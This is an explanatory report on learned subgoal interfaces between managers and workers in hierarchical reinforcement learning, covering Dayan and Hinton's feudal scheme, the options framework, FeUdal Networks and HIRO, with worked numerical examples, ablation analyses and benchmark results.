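# Learned subgoal interfaces between managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

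## What is a learned subgoal interface?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent makes decisions at more than one timescale. In one family of designs, a neural network component called the manager outputs a vector of numbers every few steps. A second component, the worker, chooses the individual actions and earns an internal reward for bringing about what the vector describes. The vector is called a subgoal, or goal vector, and the connection that carries it from manager to worker is called the subgoal interface, or goal channel. The interface is learned because training determines which vectors the manager sends and, in many designs, what they represent. FeUdal Networks (2017), HIRO (2018) and Director (2022) are well-known examples, and all adapt a scheme from the early 1990s.

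Researchers build such agents mainly because they hope the agents will learn long tasks faster. They also hope that people will find the agents easier to oversee. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that the forces at a robot's joints are hard to interpret, whereas a person can follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor". They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. A subgoal vector learned in training does not come with a description in words.

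### Terms from reinforcement learning

In this example, an agent moves around a grid with two rooms. A key is in the west room and a locked door is in the east room. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent opens the door and 0 at every other step.

The agent's policy maps the current state (here its position and whether it holds the key) to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The task reward is the number that the environment returns after each action, and training aims to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

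The value function V(s) gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) gives the same expected sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). When the advantage is positive, the action does better than the policy does on average, and training makes it more likely.

On-policy methods learn only from actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy methods can also learn from the actions of an older policy or a human demonstrator, and they usually sample repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. An agent that sees only the room it is in also needs memory. A recurrent network provides this by carrying forward a latent state, a vector of internal activations that summarises past observations.

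The key-and-door task is hard for a single flat policy because its reward is sparse. An agent that moves at random must find the key, carry it to the other room and open the door before it receives any reward, and the learning algorithm must then determine which of its many actions led to that reward. A hierarchy can split the task into stages. The manager sends the worker to the key and rewards it on arrival, then does the same for the door.

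### The feudal scheme

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, NIPS 1992, often cited as 1993) described a hierarchy in which every level sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it. The hierarchy follows two principles.

Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for following instructions, whether or not the result serves the manager's own superior. Suppose the manager in the key-and-door task wrongly sends the worker to an empty corner. The worker earns its goal reward if it reaches the corner, even though the door stays shut, and earns nothing if it finds the key instead. The lower levels can therefore learn small tasks before the agent has ever solved the large one. In a two-level agent, only the manager learns from the task reward.

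Information is hidden in both directions. A sub-manager has no access to the task its manager was assigned, and a super-manager has no access to the choices its manager made while carrying out a task. Each manager observes the world only at the level of detail of its own decisions, though it still needs information about whether the level below completed the task and at what cost.

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze that they divided recursively into quarters. Managers at the intermediate levels had five commands: go north, south, east or west to the neighbouring region, or search for the goal inside the current one. A sub-manager's state included the command from above, so it could choose different actions in the same location under different commands. This is now called a goal-conditioned policy. A manager updated its estimates only after the levels below made a transition it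 had commanded, so it did not learn from lucky accidents.

On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system started more slowly than standard Q-learning, an off-policy method that learns Q(s, a) directly, because it wasted many early actions while learning not to order impossible moves. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster, and a similar pattern appeared after the experimenters moved the goal. The comparison is loose, since Dayan and Hinton said they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters. More importantly for this report, the feudal system also learned to carry out large moves that the current goal never required, such as crossing east from one quarter of the maze to the next, while the Q-learner learned only how to reach a single goal.

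The paper also gives an early account of what a command means. A command need not mean anything to a sub-manager at first. The sub-manager learns to maximise its reward under whatever command is in force, and after learning, a command's meaning for the sub-manager is how it influences the sub-manager's choices. In the maze, "south" also referred to the region to the south, because the manager gave rewards according to a hand-drawn grid that training could not change. Learned goal spaces give up this fixed reference, wholly or in part. Dayan and Hinton anticipated this step when they suggested that a manager could use the states it had observed as goals for its sub-managers, and that the only requirement would be to reward the appropriate transitions consistently. This is easy to guarantee with a fixed grid but much harder when the goals come from a network that is still changing.

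They acknowledged two drawbacks. Each sub-manager has to learn every task that its manager might set, including useless ones. A coarse view can also leave out information that affects what happens next, and the manager's problem may then have no solution. In the key-and-door task, a manager that sees which room the agent is in, but not whether the agent holds the key, cannot learn when to send the worker to the door.

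### How options differ

In the other main framework for hierarchy, an upper-level policy picks an option instead of passing a goal. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined an option as a course of action with three components: a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which the option may start. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step.) For example, an option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, stops once the door is open, and is available only where there is a door. Once an option terminates, the upper-level policy picks again.

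If the example agent had options for fetching the key, changing rooms and opening the door, its upper level would send an index such as 2. The index selects a piece of behaviour rather than describing a result, and in this classical form the sub-policy takes no goal as an input. Designers often train each option on its own objective, but the upper level never sends that objective through the channel.

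Each framework has drawbacks. A feudal agent may settle for worse behaviour than the best flat policy, as Murphy notes, because every level learns from local goals. Some skills, such as driving in a circle, also have no end state to set as a goal. Options can cover such skills and can match the best flat policy, but they too can degenerate, for instance when the upper level switches options at almost every step. The advantage of goal vectors is generalisation. A single worker network serves all goals, and the manager can set a goal it has never set before, since a vector close to familiar ones should produce similar behaviour.

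The frameworks overlap. Murphy treats goal-reaching as a special case of options, with one option per goal and a termination rule that ends the option when the state is similar enough to the goal. Klissarov and colleagues likewise list goals among the ways to identify an option, along with indices, continuous embeddings and programs.

### Three forms of goal vector

Suppose the example agent is at column 6, row 3, written (6, 3), and the key is to the north-west at (2, 7). The manager can express "go to the key" in at least three ways.

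| Form | What the manager sends | What earns the worker its goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | (2, 7) | A small remaining distance to (2, 7) |
| Direction of change | (−4, +4) | Movement whose direction agrees with (−4, +4) |
| Discrete code | 5, out of 8 possible codes | An outcome that matches whatever code 5 stands for |

A target state refers to the same square wherever the agent is, whereas the end point of a direction depends on where the worker starts. For example, the direction (−4, +4) leads from (6, 3) to the key, but from (12, 3) to (8, 7). However, the worker can use one learned skill, heading north-west, anywhere on the grid. A common measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the requested and actual movement. If the manager requests north-west, a worker that goes north-west scores 1, one that goes due north scores about 0.71, and one that goes south-east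 scores −1. If only the angle counts, the worker keeps receiving reward after it passes the key. If the length also counts, the vector becomes an offset and specifies a definite end point. FeUdal Networks use directions in a learned space, while HIRO uses offsets from the current state.

The code 5 has no geometry and no inherent connection to an outcome such as fetching a key, so the method has to supply that connection. In Director, a decoder network expands the code into a full target state, and the worker earns its reward for approaching that state. Other methods train a classifier to infer the code from the states the worker visits, and reward the worker when the classifier succeeds. This guarantees less because, as Klissarov and colleagues observe, it ensures only that different codes go with distinguishable behaviour. Code 5 might come to mean "fetch the key" or just "stay close to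 the left wall".

Grid coordinates are simpler than most goal spaces, and they limit which subgoals the manager can set. A goal space of positions has no vector that represents holding the key, so a worker sent to the key's square gets its full reward for arriving, even if it doesn't pick up the key. Many learned interfaces replace coordinates with the output of a goal encoder, a network that maps observations into the goal space. Distances in that space may not match the number of steps between two places. For example, two squares on opposite sides of a wall may have almost identical encodings even though the walk between them is long.

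### Four properties to test

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between the form of an expression and its meaning. Its main example is reward. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank ways of acting in the same order. Similarly, applying the same rotation to every goal vector and adjusting the worker's input weights to match changes the numbers the manager sends but not the agent's behavior. Looking at the numbers will therefore not settle whether they carry meaning. That question divides into four properties, each of which needs its own test.

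A goal vector has *grounding* if it stands for something outside the channel, such as a square, possession of a key or a change in the camera image. Some rule must connect vectors to the environment well enough for an observer to judge whether the worker has met its subgoal.

*Stability* means that the vector's meaning stays the same during training. Representation drift directly undermines this, because updates to the goal encoder change which states a vector stands for. The worker's own learning causes a different problem: even if the vector still stands for the same square, a command that once left the worker stuck against a wall may now bring it to the key. Murphy describes how this non-stationarity makes it hard for the manager to separate the effects of its choices from those of changes in the worker.

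*Dependence* means that the worker acts differently when only the vector changes. An experimenter can check this by holding the state fixed, swapping the vector and comparing the actions.

The last property, *legibility*, is whether a person can read and set the vector. They can read it if they can predict from it where the worker will head, and they can set it if they can write their own vector and get the behaviour they intended.

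In practice, a worker can depend on the manager's vector without the vector being grounded in a goal. If the manager and worker train together on the task reward alone, the worker may come to depend heavily on the vector, since it can carry any useful information, including a memory of which rooms the agent has visited. Changing the vector then changes the worker's actions, but the vector need not correspond to any square or object that the worker should reach. Dayan and Hinton's account of meaning as influence on the sub-manager's choices fits this case, but it covers only dependence and doesn't settle whether the vector is grounded.

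A subgoal can also be grounded without the worker depending on it. The target (2, 7) refers to the same square throughout training, but an untrained worker ignores it. A fully trained worker may ignore it too. If the manager always sends the worker to the key when the agent has no key and to the door when it has one, the worker can infer the right action from the state alone. An agent whose worker does this opens the door every time and earns the full task reward. But if someone changed the target to the door's coordinates before the agent had the key, the worker would still go to the key.

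Drift in the meanings of the subgoal vectors can also leave the task score intact, if it is slow enough for the worker to adapt. But a catalogue of those meanings made after a million training steps might be wrong after two million, and a replay buffer from the same period would contain old subgoals whose meanings had changed. This drift stops once training ends and the weights stay fixed, so a catalogue made then would stay accurate.

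Legibility is the most demanding of the four. A vector of several hundred activations may refer consistently to one specific thing and steer the worker reliably, yet be unintelligible to a person without a decoder that turns it into a picture. Even with a decoder, reading a vector is easier than setting one. Someone who recognises the key in the decoded picture may be unable to compose a vector for a different object, or may compose one unlike any that the manager sent in training, with unpredictable results. An observer is most likely to be misled when the picture is clear but the worker ignores the vector. The observer would see a key in the picture, watch the agent walk to the key, and wrongly conclude that the vector had influenced it.

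## How do FeUdal Networks give a goal vector its meaning?

In FeUdal Networks, a goal vector represents a direction of change in a space that the agent learns. Two training rules give it this meaning. The first trains the manager to set goals in the direction of changes that led to more task reward than expected. The second rewards the worker for changing the state in the goal's direction. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues at DeepMind developed the design and tested it on Atari video games and in 3D mazes in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

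### From the screen to an action

At each step t, the agent receives an image and goes through six operations before it acts.

1. A convolutional network, which both levels share, turns the image into a vector z_t of 256 numbers.
2. A further layer turns z_t into the manager's latent state s_t. This layer completes the goal encoder, because goals are directions in the space of s_t.
3. The manager's recurrent network takes in s_t and outputs a vector, which the agent divides by its own length. The resulting goal g_t always has length 1, so it carries a direction but no distance.
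4. The agent adds up the goals from the last c steps (c = 10 in the experiments) and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix φ. The result, w_t, has only 16 numbers, far fewer than the goal.
5. The worker's recurrent network takes in z_t and outputs a matrix U_t, which has one row of 16 numbers for each available action.
6. Each action's score is the dot product of its row with w_t. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so the policy is π_t = softmax(U_t w_t).

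Suppose each row had two numbers instead of 16: (−1, 0) for left, (1, 0) for right and (0, 1) for up. If w_t is (2, 0), the scores are −2, 2 and 0, and the worker goes right with probability 0.87. If w_t is (0, 2), it goes up with probability 0.79. The rows depend on what the worker observes, so the same goal can produce different actions in different situations.

The manager emits a goal at every step, but two features make its influence slower than the worker's. First, the agent sums the last ten goals, so a new goal direction reaches the worker gradually. For example, three steps after the manager switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the sum is (7, 3). Second, the manager's network is a dilated LSTM, a variant of a standard recurrent network, with ten groups of memory cells that take turns updating. Each group changes only every tenth step, so it can hold information for longer.

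### How the manager learns a direction

The manager's training rule is

∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights. The advantage A_t is the discounted task reward that followed, minus the amount that the manager's value function had predicted.

Suppose the manager sent the goal (1, 0), and over the next ten steps the latent state changed by (3, 4). That change has length 5, so its cosine with the goal is 3/5, or 0.6. If the advantage is positive, the update turns the goal towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the state change. A small step might take the goal to (1, 0.08) before rescaling, which raises the cosine to 0.66. If the advantage is negative, a step of the same size in the opposite direction takes the goal to (1, −0.08), which lowers the cosine to 0.53.

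The rule therefore credits the direction the agent travelled, whether or not it matched the manager's goal. If the worker moves in a different direction and receives a reward, the manager becomes more likely to set that direction as the goal next time. By contrast, the managers in Dayan and Hinton's maze learned only from transitions they had commanded.

Vezhnevets and colleagues justify the rule as an approximate *transition policy gradient*. An ordinary policy gradient raises the log-probability of actions that turned out well. Here the manager's "action" is the state that the agent reaches c steps later, and the worker's behaviour along the way counts as part of the environment. The gradient is then the expected value of

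(R_t − V(s_t)) ∇_θ log p(s_{t+c} | s_t, g_t),

where R_t is the return, V(s_t) is its predicted value and p is the probability of ending in a given state after a given goal.

This calculation needs a formula for p. "FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the direction of the state change follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve for directions. The probability is highest along the goal and falls as the angle from it widens. The paper sets p proportional to exp(cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)). The logarithm of p is then the cosine plus a constant, and its gradient becomes the manager's training rule. A more sharply peaked distribution would only multiply the cosine by a constant, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate.

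The assumption is accurate only to the extent that the worker follows its goals, so it is poor at the start of training, before the worker has learned to do so. FeUdal Networks predicts that the assumption will become more accurate over time, because the worker's goal reward is highest when the state moves exactly in the goal's direction.

### What earns the worker its reward

At each step, the goal reward compares the last c goals with how the state has changed since the manager sent each one:

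r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to c.

For example, suppose c is 2. One step ago the goal was (1, 0), and the state has since changed by (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 1. Two steps ago the goal was (0, 1), and the state has since changed by (1, 1), which gives a cosine of about 0.71. The worker's goal reward is the average of the two, about 0.85. Doubling the length of both state changes without changing their directions would leave the reward the same.

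FeUdal Networks uses directions instead of target states partly because one direction can be useful in many places, like heading north-west on the grid. A worker should also be able to shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point.

The worker maximises R_t + αR^I_t, where R_t is the return from the task reward, R^I_t is the return from the goal reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Including the task reward relaxes Dayan and Hinton's principle of reward hiding, under which the worker would learn from the goal reward alone. The worker learns by advantage actor-critic, a standard on-policy algorithm, and can have a different discount factor from the manager's.

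Some successors also combine the goal reward with the task reward. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which spreads a hierarchy over the nodes of a graph, adds the two at every level. It also keeps the goal reward between 0 and 2, because a raw cosine can fall to −1 and would penalize lower levels early in training for ignoring latent goals they have not yet learned to follow.

### Why the worker's gradients stop at the goal

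Vezhnevets and colleagues reject training the whole network end to end, which would be the simplest approach since the network is differentiable, because it would leave the goals as "just internal latent variables" with no meaning of their own. Gradients from the worker's actions would flow back through φ into the manager and adjust the goals to make successful actions more likely, but nothing in training on the task reward would compare a goal with a change of state.

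FeUdal Networks therefore let the worker's gradients train φ but stop them before they reach the manager's goal. Only the manager's own rule then trains the goal, by comparing it with a change in latent state. The worker's goal reward uses the same comparison, so the manager and worker learn to treat a given vector as the same direction in latent space.

FeUdal Networks also treats the latent states s_t and s_{t+c} as fixed when computing the gradient of the cosine, even though the network produces them. Otherwise the network could raise the cosine by changing how it encodes the screen. For example, it could make every state change look like a move in the requested direction, and the cosine would then approach 1 whatever the agent did.

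Of the four properties, these measures support grounding but do not guarantee stability, because the encoder keeps learning and its representation can still drift. The scheme also does not ensure that the directions are useful. The manager learns only from the task reward, so if the agent has never found any reward and its value function predicts none, the advantage is zero and the goals receive no correction. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a manager trained on sparse rewards may send goals that fail to drive the worker's learning.

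### Can the worker ignore the manager?

Vezhnevets and colleagues claim that the architecture guarantees that the worker's policy depends on the manager's goals. Their projection φ multiplies the summed goals by a matrix without adding a constant (a bias). They reason that the worker could ignore the manager only if φ always produced the same non-zero vector, which it cannot do without a bias.

This is true if the goals can point in every direction, since φ maps opposite goals to opposite outputs. But a manager may use only some directions. The following counterexample is this report's own analysis. Suppose every goal is either (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1, and φ keeps only the first coordinate. The output is then 0.8 for both goals, so the worker receives 8 after ten outputs are summed, whichever goals the manager chose. The worker can still produce any action probabilities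 it needs through U_t, which depends on its own observations and memory.

In the full-sized network, φ can discard even more differences between goals, because it outputs only 16 numbers. If a goal had 256 numbers, φ would discard at least 240 independent directions, and two goals that differed only in those directions would have the same effect. The agent limits this problem by occasionally replacing the manager's goal with a random vector to encourage exploration. In the example, a random vector would usually change the first coordinate, so the worker would still react to the noise, but not to the manager's choice between the two goals.

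The goal reward discourages this kind of blindness. Suppose the manager sends the two goals equally often in the same situation. A worker that cannot tell them apart does best by moving the state along (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with both, while a worker that can tell them apart can earn 1. Since φ learns from the worker's gradients, this difference of 0.2, weighted by α, pushes φ to pass on the second coordinate. The push is weaker when the goals are more alike. If they are 20 degrees apart, a worker that ignores the difference can still earn 0.98. A worker also doesn't need the channel if the screen already reveals which goal the manager will send, as in the key-and-door task. The task reward may also favour a different movement.

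### What happens when the goal stays fixed

The architecture cannot guarantee that a trained worker responds to its goals, so this has to be tested by experiment. Vezhnevets and colleagues did so on Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. They recorded goals that the manager had sent during play, picked one and fed it to the worker as a constant input for a whole episode. They repeated this with other goals and averaged the images of the submarine. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air.

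A similar experiment used a water maze, where the agent searches a circular pool for a hidden platform. Random goals, each held for 200 steps, sent the agent along different paths from the same starting point.

These results show directly, though only qualitatively, that the worker's behavior depends on the goal vector. They are weaker evidence of grounding, because the maps show where the submarine went but not whether the latent state moved in the direction of the goal. A worker that had learned an arbitrary behavior for each vector could have produced similar maps.

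The FeUdal Networks paper presents evidence of grounding from Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with deadly traps and very few rewards. For each step in the first room, it finds the future frame whose change in latent state best matches the current goal, then counts how often each frame is the best match. The counts peak at a few useful places, two of which, the ladder and the key, roughly coincide with subgoals that other researchers had earlier specified by hand.

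The peaks suggest that many of the manager's goals consistently pointed towards the same places. But the search always returns a best match, even if the cosine is low, so the counts alone do not show how closely the worker followed its goals. An observer also could not have read "key" directly from the vector, because finding where it pointed required a search through the agent's later experience.

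### Scores on games and mazes

The main baseline was a flat LSTM agent with the same perceptual network design and roughly the same number of parameters as FeUdal Networks. Each method's curve is the average of the five runs with the best final scores, out of 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings. The curves therefore show what each method can achieve with favourable settings, not how a typical run performs.

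On Montezuma's Revenge, the hierarchical agent solved the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps, then visited several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. The baseline took more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for solving the first room, and stayed there until about 900 million. The baseline had been given a wider search for good settings on this game because the usual search produced no progress.

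The comparison also used different discount factors, 0.999 for the manager and 0.99 for the worker and the baseline. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 but less than 1% at 0.99. Part of the lead may therefore come from the manager giving more weight to distant rewards rather than from the goals.

Results across ten other Atari games were mixed:

- The hierarchical agent did best on Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar, Gravitar, Enduro and Frostbite. On Frostbite it beat the other agents by a factor of seven, and on Enduro every version of the baseline failed completely.
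- The two kinds of agent performed about equally on Hero and Space Invaders.
- The LSTM baseline won on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" suggests that Seaquest and Breakout favour an agent that pursues immediate rewards, since the baseline did best there with a discount factor of only 0.95. The paper also uses Seaquest to show that different fixed goals produce different behaviour. The goals therefore influenced behaviour in Seaquest without giving the agent an advantage over a flat policy.

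The hierarchical agent also learned faster and reached higher rewards on 3D memory tasks. In the water maze, it first searched widely for the platform, then on later attempts within the same episode searched along a circle at the platform's distance from the centre. The baseline circled at about the same radius every time and didn't appear to use its memory.

FeUdal Networks also compares its agent with option-critic, a method that learns options end to end from the task reward. After 200 million steps, the feudal agent scored about the same as option-critic on Seaquest, twice as much on Ms. Pac-Man, over three times as much on Zaxxon and more than 20 times as much on Asterix. The option-critic scores come from that method's original paper, and FeUdal Networks acknowledges that its own flat baseline was much stronger than the one option-critic had matched. The gaps are therefore not due only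 to the difference between goals and options.

### Which parts matter

Vezhnevets and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the agent. The table compares each variant with the full design.

| Variant | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end gradients | The worker's gradients trained the goals, and there was no goal reward | Much worse |
| Standard policy gradient | The manager output the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the agent sampled goals | Much worse |
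| Absolute goals | Goals were target states instead of directions | Much worse |
| Goal reward only | The worker received no task reward | Worse, but better than the three variants above |
| One-step horizon (c = 1) | The manager compared its goal with the change over a single step | Worse, but by less than in the other ablations |
| No dilation | The manager used an ordinary LSTM | Failed |

The end-to-end result fits the paper's case for blocking gradients, but that variant also lacked the goal reward, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. It also measured scores, while the argument for blocking gradients concerned what the goals mean. An end-to-end agent could in principle score well with meaningless goals.

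The variant with only goal reward is more informative about the channel because its worker never learned from the task reward, so its performance on the task had to come from following the manager's goals. It still learned fairly well, which suggests that the goals carried useful information about the task. Restoring the task reward improved the scores further, so the goals did not supply everything the worker needed.

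The result for c = 1 is harder to reconcile with the usual case for hierarchy. If the benefit came mainly from planning ten steps ahead, a one-step horizon should have removed most of it. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* suggests that learning the problem in two forms, as state transitions and as actions, captures more of its structure. If so, some of the benefit comes from the extra training signal rather than from long-range subgoals.

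FeUdal Networks also reports results for different values of α, the weight of the goal reward. Scores rose clearly with α on Gravitar and Amidar, while on other games the best value could be below 1. In a separate test, a flat agent with the dilated LSTM generally did worse than both the ordinary LSTM baseline and the full design, so the dilated LSTM alone does not explain the gains.

The last experiment tested whether the division of labour helps when the agent's actions change. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. In this experiment, an agent trained that way continued training without action repeat. The manager's horizon and dilation were multiplied by four, so that both covered the same stretch of game time, and the discounts were adjusted. The transferred hierarchical agent beat a similarly transferred LSTM agent and both kinds of agent trained from scratch. It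 benefited from transfer in every game tested, while the LSTM agent benefited only in Ms. Pac-Man.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" interprets this as evidence that the manager learns which changes of state are worthwhile, independently of how the worker's actions bring them about. But the experiment transferred the whole agent's parameters, including the worker's. Keeping the manager and replacing the worker with an untrained one would have tested the interpretation more directly.

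### How much did the hierarchy help?

Later researchers disagree about these results. Vezhnevets and colleagues claim that their agent dramatically outperforms a strong baseline on tasks that need memory or long-term credit assignment, and Klissarov and colleagues repeat that it did significantly better than a non-hierarchical agent. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), who introduced Director in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, object that the worker in FeUdal Networks also received the task reward, which casts doubt on the manager's contribution, and that the FeUdal agent showed no clear benefit over the LSTM baseline.

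The first objection is sound for the headline scores. A worker with access to the task reward can learn parts of the task by itself, so a high score does not show how much it relied on its goals. The variant whose worker received only the goal reward answers this objection in part. The second objection seems too strong for Montezuma's Revenge, Frostbite and the memory tasks, where the reported differences were large. It is fairer for the Atari results as a whole, because the baseline matched or beat FeUdal Networks on half of the ten games and the curves averaged only the best five of 100 runs.

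Evidence from other tasks is less favourable. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the HIRO paper, reports that a version with the main FeUdal components did not learn well on the paper's own tasks. Researchers still use the design as a baseline and have kept its mixed reward. For example, *HERAKLES* (2025), a paper on hierarchical agents built with language models, re-implemented the design with a ten-step horizon and a goal-reward weight of 0.5.

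## What happens to old commands as the worker learns, and how does HIRO repair them?

FeUdal Networks learn on-policy, whereas HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction) reuses past experience from a replay buffer. HIRO therefore needs less interaction with the environment, which is important on a physical robot. But its manager also learns from goals it sent to older versions of the worker, and the current worker may respond to those goals differently.

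### How an accurate record becomes false

Suppose a worker moves along a line and the manager sends it a new goal every two steps. The agent earns a task reward of 1 if it is within 0.1 of position 1 after the second step. Early in training, when the worker is at position 0, the manager sends the goal 4, which means "move 4 to the right". The untrained worker takes two steps of 0.5, ends at position 1 and happens to earn the reward. The agent stores the starting position, the goal, the two steps, the reward and the final position.

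Later, the worker learns to cover half of the remaining distance at each step. If the manager sends goal 4 from position 0, the worker goes to 2 and then to 3, and earns nothing. Yet training on the old record still raises the manager's estimate of the value of sending that goal from position 0. The record was accurate when the agent stored it, but the worker is part of the manager's environment and has since changed.

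HIRO corrects only the manager's records because the worker's own records are less affected by changes in its behavior. Each worker record holds a state, a goal, an action and the next state. The physics that turned the action into the next state stay the same, and a fixed formula can recompute the goal reward from the stored numbers. With a learned goal encoder, updates to the encoder would change those rewards.

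### Goals as changes in raw observations

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses no goal encoder. In its experiments, a goal has one number for each positional measurement of a simulated robot, including its torso location and joint angles. Each number specifies the desired change in that measurement. If the manager sends goal g_t in state s_t, the worker should bring the measurements close to s_t + g_t within c steps, after which the manager sends a new goal.

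In between, a fixed formula called the goal transition updates the goal at every step:

h(s_t, g_t, s_{t+1}) = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}.

This subtracts the movement that the worker has just made, so the target stays in the same place. The worker's goal reward is the remaining distance with a minus sign:

r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖.

Suppose the robot is at (2, 0) and the goal is (4, 0), so the target is (6, 0). The worker moves to (3, 1). The updated goal is (2, 0) + (4, 0) − (3, 1) = (3, −1), and the reward is −√(3² + 1²), or about −3.16. A step straight towards the target, to (3, 0), would have earned −3.

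Because the formulas contain only measurements, the goal (4, 0) stands for the same displacement throughout training. HIRO's goals are therefore grounded by construction and not subject to representation drift, and only the worker's response to them changes. The worker also receives an informative reward from its first step, before it has reached any goal and before the manager has learned anything from the task reward. It learns only from this goal reward, in line with Dayan and Hinton's principle of reward hiding.

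### Choosing a new goal for an old record

HIRO repairs a record by relabelling it. It keeps the states, actions and task rewards, and replaces the goal with one that would make the *current* worker likely to take the recorded actions. During training, the agent adds Gaussian noise to the worker's chosen actions, so a recorded action is more probable the closer it lies to the action the worker would choose now. For a candidate goal g̃, the score is

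−½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²,

where a_i is the recorded action at step i, s_i is the recorded state and μ is the current worker's policy. The goal transition supplies the later goals g̃_i from the first one. A score of zero would mean that the current worker chooses exactly the recorded actions.

HIRO scores ten candidate goals and keeps the best. One is the original goal, and another is the change the worker achieved. The other eight are sampled from a Gaussian centred on the achieved change. Its standard deviation is a quarter of the permitted range, or 5 units for horizontal position, where goals may run from −10 to 10.

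In the example on the line, both recorded steps were 0.5, and the current worker covers half of the remaining distance. The table shows three candidates, assuming one of the random samples is 1.25.

| Candidate goal | First step the current worker would choose | Second step it would choose, from position 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (original goal) | 2 | 1.75 | −1.91 |
| 1 (achieved change) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
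| 1.25 (random sample) | 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.02 |

HIRO selects the goal 1.25 and pairs it with the task reward of 1 in the repaired record. The record is now accurate because, if the manager sends 1.25 from position 0, the current worker moves to 0.625 and then to about 0.94, close enough to position 1 to earn the reward. The best label will change again as the worker keeps learning.

The correction is approximate because the ten candidate goals may not include a good one, or no good one may exist. For instance, if an early worker moved at random, no goal would make a trained worker repeat its steps.

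A standard alternative is importance weighting, which keeps the original goal and weights each record by how much more or less probable its actions have become. The weight is the product of the probability ratios for every step between two goals, so small differences compound. Over ten steps, a ratio of 1.5 per step gives a weight of about 58, while a ratio of 0.5 gives about 0.001. This estimator is unbiased, but *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* found it too variable to work well. The paper also tested picking the goal that brought the weight closest to 1, and relabelling on the assumption that the worker roughly reaches its goals. Neither did better in preliminary experiments.

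### Results on four tasks

The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, in four tasks:

- **Ant Gather:** the ant collects apples, worth 1 point each, and avoids bombs, which cost 1 point each.
- **Ant Maze:** the ant walks to the far end of a U-shaped corridor.
- **Ant Push:** a movable block stands between the ant and its target. Walking straight ahead jams the block in the way, so the ant has to go round to the left and push the block to the right.
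- **Ant Fall:** a chasm separates the ant from its target. The ant has to push a block into the chasm and walk across it.

The table shows the average score on Gather and the success rate on the other tasks for the best policy found within 10 million steps. Each value is the mean of ten runs, with its standard error.

| Method | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
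| HIRO with a learned goal space | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| HIRO with a version of FeUdal's manager rule | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| HIRO with FeUdal's cosine reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
| All three FeUdal components | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| SNN4HRL | 1.92 ± 0.52 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
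| VIME | 1.42 ± 0.90 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

SNN4HRL first trains a set of varied skills, then a manager that switches among them. VIME is a non-hierarchical method that rewards exploration. On Maze and Fall, HIRO leads every other method by more than twice the larger of the two standard errors. The same is true on Push, except against the version with FeUdal's manager rule. That version's results varied so much between runs that its standard error is larger than the gap. HIRO's advantage on Gather is also uncertain, and VIME matched it after more than 25 million steps.

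The FeUdal rows show results for HIRO with equivalents of three FeUdal components added, first separately and then together. The researchers tested these versions because FeUdal's official code was unavailable, so the results do not show how the original agent would have performed. They left out the dilated LSTM because their tasks had few input dimensions and the agent could observe the full state.

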